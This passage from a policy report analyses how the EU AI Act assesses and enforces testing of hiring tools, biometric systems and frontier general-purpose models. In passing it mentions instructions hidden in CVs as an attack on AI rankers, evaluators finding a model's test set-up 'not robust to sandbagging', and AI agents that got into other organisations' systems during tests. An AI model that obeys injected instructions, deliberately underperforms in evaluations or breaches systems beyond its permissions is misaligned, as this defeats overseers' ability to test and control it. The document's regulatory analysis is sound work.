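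In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its reluctance is understandable, because a full set would repeat years of work. But it could write a short set covering only what the drafts leave open, such as the measure of bias and the acceptable gap for hiring tools.

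### Who should settle questions of rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents.

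Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support part of the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and says they do once they are cited in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286.

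The Commission treats drafts differently, arguing that they have no legal effect and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards. DIN offered the German edition of prEN 18228 from €173.40 during its public comment period (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). That price could easily deter an applicant who wanted to comment on how the standard treats discrimination, though a large software company would hardly notice it. The code of conduct for meetings also forbids participants to reveal who said what, or the speaker's employer, without consent.

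In its reply to the complaint, the Commission describes standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. The standards are voluntary, so a provider can show in another way that it meets the law, although this usually costs more and carries more legal risk. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers, and the Commission reviews every standard before citing it. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object afterwards. However, the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and some technical content also raises questions of rights, such as how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

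The Commission also points to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the charge of domination, but it doesn't show who writes the text, and the "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. The EU helps fund four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work of all kinds. Average yearly EU funding ranges from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The Commission adds that anyone can comment during the enquiry, but this has been a weaker safeguard since October 2025 because some comments may have no effect until the next version.

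In her decision of 25 November 2026, which appears alongside the reply from the European Commission (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She nevertheless asked for more openness, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later. In April, she had pointed out that the court has not ruled on whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

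More openness about the committee would help, but it would not show how much unequal treatment a particular tool is allowed to produce. The drafts on risk and bias let each provider decide that. According to Napolitano, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile that records the decision. Applicants would learn more if each provider had to publish the measure it chose, the tolerance it set and the result.

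## Assessing the conformity of a high-risk system in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, so the company can start selling the CV tool without an outside check of the limit it sets for unequal treatment. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment procedure.

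### Classifying the tool

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of one. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 6 exempts a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that only converted CVs to a common format might be exempt. CV-sorting software would not be, because it influences whose application the recruiter reads, and because Article 6 denies the exemption to any listed system that profiles people.

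A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required a short public summary of those reasons, but the July 2026 amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed that requirement. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but applicants can't see even a summary.

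An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants may have changed the chatbot's purpose and so become a provider too, with a provider's duties. If so, the amended Act requires the chatbot's original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, and any provider can add such a statement to its terms.

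### Testing against thresholds the provider chooses

The main testing duty is in Article 9 of the Act, on risk management. Providers must test a high-risk system before sale and, "as appropriate", during development. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" (European Commission, *Article 9*, online edition of the Act).

Article 9's wording is better than a simple duty to test. A provider that measured an eight-point gap between men and women and only then set a limit of ten would break the rule. But the article doesn't require providers to file their thresholds with anyone, so the main evidence of when a provider set them will be its own dated records. The article also gives no confidence level or sample size, so a provider could set a limit of 1% for successful hidden instructions, test 50 altered CVs and pass the tool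 when none succeeds, although the true rate could be as high as 5.8%.

Article 9 requires that the risks remaining after the provider's controls be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. For a hiring tool, the provider makes it.

Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers misuse resulting from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". It does not limit this to customers' behaviour, so it arguably covers an applicant who hides instructions in a CV.

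A test for disparate impact may need data on real applicants' ethnic origin or health, which data protection law treats as sensitive. The 2026 amendments moved the Act's permission to use such data for detecting bias into a new Article 4a, so that providers can rely on it before the high-risk duties start. The provider must show that other data, including invented data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A test that uses matched pairs of invented CVs doesn't need this permission.

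Under Article 60, a provider that wants to test the tool on real vacancies before sale must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. An official can then object to a weak test before it starts. Laboratory tests do not need this approval.

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy and security

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life but doesn't set the level. The Commission must also encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks, but the article sets no deadline or minimum score (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

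Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The employer can then compare this figure with those of other products. But accuracy is hard to define for a ranking, and a figure based on past recruiters' choices would be higher if the tool copied their prejudices.

Article 15's cybersecurity duty covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a CV with hidden instructions. The provider therefore has to protect against this attack, but it can choose how to look for weaknesses because neither Article 9 nor Article 15 mentions red-teaming. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions.

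Some systems will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but it still has to meet the article's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

### The file, the declaration and the CE marking

Article 17 requires a written quality management system, for which EN 18286 is now available. Small and medium-sized companies can meet some of its elements in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked companies. Before July 2026, only microenterprises could do so.

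Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to describe the test data, the metrics and the potentially discriminatory impacts, and to include test logs and dated, signed test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Many makers of hiring software are small, so the Commission should make sure that its form still requires test logs.

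The tool company also needs evidence from its model supplier. Article 25 requires a written agreement between them specifying the information, technical access and help that the tool company needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. A small firm negotiating with a large model maker can therefore cite a legal duty that binds both companies, though the Act leaves the details to the contract.

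*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verify that the development process and post-market monitoring plans match that documentation. The provider reviews existing evidence and doesn't have to run a new test, involve an outside reviewer or write a report on the review.

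The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions such as "Has technical documentation been drawn up?" Questions like this help a company find gaps, but the company could truthfully answer yes even if its testing was very weak.

If the provider of a hiring tool is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for that claim. It adds the CE marking, in digital form if the tool is online, and registers the tool in the EU database. The marking means that the provider has declared its own product compliant.

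| Step | Resulting document | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Written reasons, if the provider claims an exemption | Authorities, on request |
| Risk management and testing | Risk management records, thresholds and test reports | The provider; authorities, on request |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Employers, and the public through the database |
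| Quality management | Written policies and procedures | The provider; authorities, on request |
| Technical documentation | The full file | Authorities, on request |
| Internal control | None required | Nobody outside the company |
| Declaration of conformity | Signed declaration | Authorities, and the public through the database |
| CE marking | A mark on the product or its interface | Anyone who uses the tool |
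| Registration | Database entry | The public |

A national equality body that needs the file for its work can also obtain it. Under the amended Article 77, the body asks the market surveillance authority, which must get any documents it doesn't have from the provider. A rejected applicant has no comparable right to the test reports.

### Which of the eight fields the Act fills in

For a hiring tool, Articles 9 and 15 and the procedure around them settle some of the eight fields and leave others open:

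| Field | What the Act fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The whole high-risk system | Which versions and settings to test |
| Trigger | Before sale, with a new assessment after a substantial modification | When to test during development |
| Method | Metrics defined in advance; protection against certain attacks | Which metrics, comparisons and attacks to use |
| Effort | Nothing specific | The hours, attempts and sample size |
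| Pass mark | A probabilistic threshold, set before the test | The threshold and the confidence level |
| Tester | The provider is responsible | Whether to hire an outsider |
| Record | Logs and signed reports, kept for ten years | How much to publish beyond the required documents |
| Consequence | A system that breaches the requirements may not go on sale | Whether missing its own threshold amounts to a breach, at least at first |

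An authority could challenge a threshold as not "appropriate", but it would have to explain which threshold would be appropriate, and the Act provides no number as a starting point.

### Biometric systems and the notified body

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its first point covers three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Software that searches a stadium crowd for the faces of banned fans, for example, performs remote identification. Of the listed uses, only these three may require the provider to use a notified body, depending on harmonised standards.

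Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where applicable, can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. If a standard is listed in the Official Journal with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

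The stadium system needs an outside assessment until the Official Journal cites standards for Articles 9 to 15 or the Commission adopts common specifications. Once those standards are cited, a provider that applies them in full can assess itself. The current drafts let the provider decide how much risk is acceptable, so finishing them could remove the outside assessor without setting a fixed threshold for passing. Self-assessment would be easy to defend if the standards set firm limits.

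The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the outside assessment, in which a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out "adequate tests" itself, "as appropriate".

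The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity. It must give reasons for its request, and its access is subject to the law on trade secrets. This protects companies from unnecessary demands, but it could delay the assessment by weeks when the model's internal signals are the best evidence of a hidden fault.

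If the system complies, the body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use. The body may issue it after accepting the provider's own test results, without testing the system itself. If the system doesn't comply, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

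The body also audits the quality system periodically, can visit the premises and may run more tests during an audit. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent.

The provider normally chooses the notified body, so the body has an incentive to be lenient. The 2026 amendments changed this for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including many built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. This would be a good model for other third-party assessments under the Act.

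### AI inside regulated products

According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product. For example, software that looks for skin cancer in photographs may already need approval as a medical device.

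The manufacturer follows the existing procedure for the product, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements. For the skin-cancer software, medical device law requires evidence of clinical safety and performance. The AI Act adds other requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and automatic logging. The software might find enough cancers overall to satisfy a clinical assessor but miss many on dark skin because its training photographs included too few examples of dark skin. One assessment has to deal with both findings, so the assessor needs to understand both medicine and machine learning.

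Jacobs and colleagues studied how well the older procedures suit AI. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside assessment, but their comparison of the legal texts is detailed. Many product laws let manufacturers choose procedures in which nobody audits the quality management system. Such procedures are a weak basis for judging software whose behaviour may change through use, or whose errors nobody can predict from a single inspection, though they can work for a product whose design stays the same.

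The Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added the quality system to these assessments but dropped the rules on examining and testing the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some procedures would then check only the organisation. The final law requires both checks, applying Annex VII's rules on data access, further tests and model access as well as its rules on assessing and monitoring the quality system.

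An AI component does not count as high-risk if the product around it needs no third-party assessment, even if adding AI makes the product more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt from third-party assessment even when the device rules treat them as higher-risk. None of the high-risk requirements apply to AI in those exempt devices, and the amendments did not change this.

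Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. If AI standards are late, a manufacturer could therefore have to hire a notified body for a product it used to assess itself.

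Manufacturers can combine the risk and quality procedures required by the AI Act and by product law to reduce duplication. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. Until then, a manufacturer can't be sure which requirements its assessor will check. Machinery has moved to a separate arrangement, in which the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery law. Cars and aircraft were already outside the joint procedure.

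### Dates and a shortage of assessors

The original Act would have applied the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

A system already on the market at the deadline, such as a tool first sold in November 2027, won't have to meet the high-risk requirements until its provider significantly changes its design. According to the amending law's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Providers therefore have a reason to release a tool just before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design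 hasn't changed, so a rejected applicant for a council job could gain protection before an applicant to a private firm that uses the same tool.

The amendments also try to increase the supply of notified bodies. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment where the product law provides for it, and can reuse documents from earlier designations. A new list of codes defines what each body may assess. Some codes cover a product law or a type of biometric system, and others cover a technology, such as generative AI or systems that process images. A body with experience of X-ray machines therefore doesn't automatically qualify to assess a language model. The list has no code for hiring tools because they don't need a notified body.

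Bodies that already assess products may also assess the AI inside them under certain conditions, including earlier checks of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for products begin in August 2028. The article sets only a deadline for applications. The Commission should clarify whether the power also ends in January 2028, because a body still waiting for designation that August would need to know whether it could issue certificates.

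NANDO, the Commission's public database, gives the official count of designated bodies. Before the amendments were finally adopted, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might start only in early 2027. On that timetable, no medical device body would be designated under the AI Act by December 2026. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

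BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that DEKRA, a German testing company, was the first body to gain accreditation for biometric systems. DEKRA still needs a member state to designate it before it can issue certificates under the Act.

### Whether providers should judge themselves

Self-assessment is common in European product law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, legislators should choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. The provider knows its product best, remains legally responsible for it and can face a product liability claim even if the product carries the CE marking. If every hiring tool, exam-marking program and credit-scoring system needed assessment by a notified body, there would be a long queue for the few available bodies, and small companies would suffer most.

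The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates predate hiring tools built on large language models, and they look low. The expert attacks planned for the CV tool would alone cost about €30,000, at least four times the estimate for verification. A regulator who wants serious testing has to accept higher costs than the Commission used to justify the Act, whoever does the testing.

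The comparison with ordinary products is weaker for discrimination. A manufacturer assessing its own electric kettle can use standards with measurable safety limits, and a customer who gets a shock will know that something is wrong. The provider of the CV tool chooses the fairness measure and the acceptable gap, then decides whether its own tool has passed. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name will probably never find out, and the employer may not notice either, so bad publicity and lost sales put little pressure on the provider.

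The Act's treatment of biometrics makes it harder to defend letting makers of hiring tools assess their own systems. When no harmonised standard exists, the maker of a face-recognition system must go to a notified body, presumably because nobody has yet defined what compliance means. Makers of hiring tools face the same uncertainty when they have no standard to follow.

A notified body could catch a badly designed test or a false report, but it would still have to judge a ten-point gap without a legal limit to compare it with. A common measure of bias and a maximum gap would help applicants more than outside assessment alone, because they would bind the provider and give any assessor a definite standard to apply.

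Article 43 lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough bodies are available. For hiring tools, it could start with the rule on further tests and have a notified body repeat the matched-pair test on each new product. That would take far less of the body's time than a full assessment and would provide an outside check on the result that matters most to applicants.

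## Testing duties for the most capable general-purpose models in the EU

The language model inside the CV tool needs no conformity assessment, declaration of conformity or CE marking. The AI Act requires these for high-risk systems and covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. This makes some sense, because a conformity assessment judges a product largely by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A model maker can therefore release even its most powerful model without a certificate or the Commission's approval.

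### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code of Practice's safety chapter expected Article 55 to cover 5 to 15 providers, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

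According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on. As part of the evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, so a red team that only looked for ways to cheat a CV ranking would not satisfy this duty.

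Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can rely on the Code. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although it gives no presumption of conformity.

### The Code as a specification

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. A company that signs the Code writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks, fully assesses the risks of a model before releasing it, and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The table separates what an outsider could check from what depends on judgement.

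| Item | What the Code asks for | Measurable or a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; any others the provider identifies | Measurable for the four named risks, judgement for the rest |
| Risk scenarios | An "appropriate" number, in appropriate detail | Judgement |
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable risk tiers, at least one of them not yet reached, and a safety margin | Measurable once set; where to set them is judgement |
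| Elicitation | State-of-the-art methods that at least match the relevant misusers and the expected use | Judgement |
| Tests of safeguards | Testing under attack, in appropriate breadth and depth | Judgement |
| Evaluation team | Technical and subject expertise, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work | Mostly measurable, though the qualifications are only indicative |
| Time and resources | Adequate staff, computing power and time, with 20 business days as an example | Judgement, with one number as a guide |
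| Outside evaluators | Required unless the model is "similarly safe" or a search for evaluators fails | Measurable, except for the quality of the search |
| "Similarly safe" model | Benchmark scores no higher than a reference model's, and no materially greater risk | Scores are measurable, "materially" is judgement |
| Model Report | All relevant results, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Measurable |

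Discrimination isn't one of the four named risks. A provider has to consider it when listing possible risks, but can conclude that it isn't systemic. The company behind the CV tool could therefore rent a model that has never been tested on CVs, even if its maker has thoroughly tested whether it helps people make bioweapons.

The developer sets its own acceptance criteria. It might define a tier as "takes over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts". Anyone with access to the test could check whether a model had reached that tier, but the developer chose both the network and the 50% threshold. Reaching a tier doesn't automatically block a release, because the developer can add safeguards, assess the model again and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

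The Code is stricter than the rules for hiring tools about disclosing these criteria. A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Later versions must include a dated list of changes with reasons, so the Office could spot a limit that the signatory changed shortly before a release. But the approval deadline depends on the release date, and the signatory may have finished most of its tests by then.

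For elicitation, the Code requires developers to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, but it does not specify those abilities. By contrast, its rules on protecting models from theft describe one class of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar description of potential misusers would give evaluators a definite level of effort to match, and make it possible to judge whether 20 business days is enough to imitate someone who has months.

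The Code requires evaluations to be rigorous, but it mentions large enough samples and statistical power only as examples of how to show this, and it doesn't set a confidence level. The five random samples per evaluation are a useful but small minimum, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a model recognised the test in a tenth of its transcripts, five random samples would miss all of those transcripts 59% of the time.

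The Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends a shorter one without delay. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply in either case, so millions of people may be using a model before an official has read how the developer tested it.

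### The exemption for a "similarly safe" model

A developer shouldn't have to repeat everything after a small update. If a new model is similarly safe to a reference model, the Code lets the developer skip the outside evaluation, the six-monthly update of the Model Report and the published summary. The developer must still run light benchmarks, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The new model's risk scenarios must also not differ materially from those of the reference model.

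Models already on sale when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. This matters less now because a leading model of late 2026 would easily outscore them. Other reference models must have completed the full assessment, but the Code leaves it somewhat unclear whether a model that used the exemption has done so. If it has, small updates could add up to a large increase in ability without any outsider testing the result. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every update with the last model that outsiders evaluated.

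Saturated benchmarks are another weak point, because the new model could be more dangerous and still score the same on them. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, so the Office could object, but only after seeing the report.

If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time to leave the developer's own model in use when the main argument for its safety no longer holds.

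### Who signed, and what follows for those who did not

As of 1 August 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

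Article 55 applies to a company whether or not it signs the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate that its own methods are adequate, which could take more work than following the Code. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign, but officials should be just as ready to question a signatory's tests, since the Code leaves so much to the signatory's discretion.

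### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and require changes. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

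The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board.

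Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A provider can also be fined for refusing to give information or access. Without that penalty, a company with something to hide could be better off denying inspectors access to its model.

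### The rules for an evaluation and a fine

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission must use Articles 92 and 101.

The Commission may ask for *access* to the source code, the model weights and the servers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can have as much access as the provider's own employees, if this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Its decision to request access must specify the technical means and the deadline, and may set a minimum speed so that the provider can't slow a test by limiting the number of queries. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which helps keep the test questions secret.

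*Outside experts* can carry out the evaluation for the Commission, which may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel or under the EU's procurement rules. The Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts they have had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential material. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment over an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. That should stop providers from using weak objections to remove a demanding evaluator.

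*The right to respond* begins when the Commission sends preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence, and can ask for more time. It can see the documents the findings mention, with secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider can normally see the whole file unredacted, apart from internal papers and certain confidential material held by authorities. They must not share what they see with the provider.

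*Time limits* on the Commission are loose. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it makes a prima facie finding of infringement.

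The March draft already contained the broad access and the power over logging. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported both for the Future of Life Institute. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which the evaluators said that their set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. He also made seven recommendations, and the final text fully adopts very few of the changes he asked for:

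| Recommendation | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for experts | Requires a declaration of interests and allows dismissal, but has no ban on joining a provider afterwards |
| Interim measures for models already on sale, and during proceedings | Still mentions only the period before proceedings, and doesn't expressly cover models on sale |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain | No specific protection |
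| Rules for periodic penalty payments | Mentions such payments but sets no amount or procedure |
| Published summaries and evidence from civil society | Neither |
| Enough time for evaluations | Left to each decision |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not mentioned, though employee-level access should cover both |

On independence, Uuk compares the 12-month look-back period with the three years used by the European Medicines Agency and the five used by the European Food Safety Authority. But he also proposes exempting experts who come straight from AI companies from any limits on past ties until August 2028, because so few other people can do the work. This is a sensible compromise if the Commission publishes these experts' declarations and keeps the experts away from their former employers' models.

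The lack of protection for complainants could discourage the CV tool company from reporting its model supplier. As a downstream provider, the company can complain to the AI Office if, for instance, the supplier withholds documentation. But if the supplier learns who complained, it could raise prices or end the contract, and the company might have to rebuild its product.

### The enforcement record so far

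The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release.

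On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The number provides little information about safety testing, because Euractiv had reported that these requests concerned copyright.

The most serious cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation or proceedings for a fine against any company.

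Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because its research exemption excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could not punish a developer for carelessly letting an unreleased model escape. The Code does cover development before release and calls for secure test environments, and both companies have signed it. But it is voluntary and can hardly extend the law it helps companies to follow. The exemption would be a weaker defence if the model was already on sale, or if the developer later released it without taking the incident into account. Lawmakers should close this gap, since the most dangerous tests take place before release.

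Staffing may also limit enforcement. Shortly before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone.

### Proving what the state of the art was

The Code repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". It defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the methods that providers themselves accept as best (best practice). The Code therefore sets a higher bar than the draft risk standard for high-risk systems. Companies can't lower the requirement by all agreeing to do little. The requirement also stays current as methods improve, whereas a fixed list of tests written in July 2025 would not have suited the models of December 2026.

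The disadvantage is that a breach is hard for the Commission to prove. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in December 2026 and allows it one attempt at each task. Two months earlier, a research group had shown that ten attempts and better tools doubled the scores of similar models. In 2029 the Commission decides to fine the developer for weak elicitation. It has to show that the better method was at the forefront in December 2026, that it suited this model, and that two months was long enough to adopt it. The developer can easily find an expert who says the method was still unproven.

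The developer's own records may not help much. Signatories must be able to justify their choice of methods, but they can compile the justification when the Office asks for it, so it could give reasons they came up with only after testing. A dated plan written before testing would be better evidence.

Rival companies' Model Reports are more promising evidence. If four of five developers allowed ten attempts that autumn, the fifth would struggle to call the method obscure. The reports contain trade secrets, but the rules on access to the file allow the accused company's outside experts to examine them.

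The Office doesn't yet have a settled view on newer methods. On 27 November the European Commission invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. One aim of the workshop is to collect opinions on the state of the art. A developer that releases a model this month without embedded evaluators can therefore reasonably argue that the regulator had not yet decided what the state of the art was.

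The chairs of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. For this guidance, the Office could publish a dated list every six months of the methods it considers state of the art for each named risk. For hacking ability, the list could specify the minimum number of attempts, the tools the model must have and the kind of attacker that testers should imitate. A developer could use another method if it explained beforehand why that method was at least as good. Some developers would treat the list as the most they had to do, so the Office would have to keep it demanding. But with such a list, the Commission could compare the developer's test in the hacking case with the version in force in December 2026.

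## Disclosure laws, voluntary tests and proposals for mandatory audits elsewhere

The EU, the United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea do not make developers get official approval before releasing a powerful general-purpose AI model, as drug makers must for a new medicine. Some governments outside the EU make developers publish and follow their own safety rules. Others invite developers to submit models for testing, or plan to make outside evaluation compulsory.

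The table compares a Californian disclosure law, SB 53, with a voluntary American framework for testing models' hacking abilities and with a law that Australia's government announced in November 2026.

| Field | California's SB 53 | US federal framework | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
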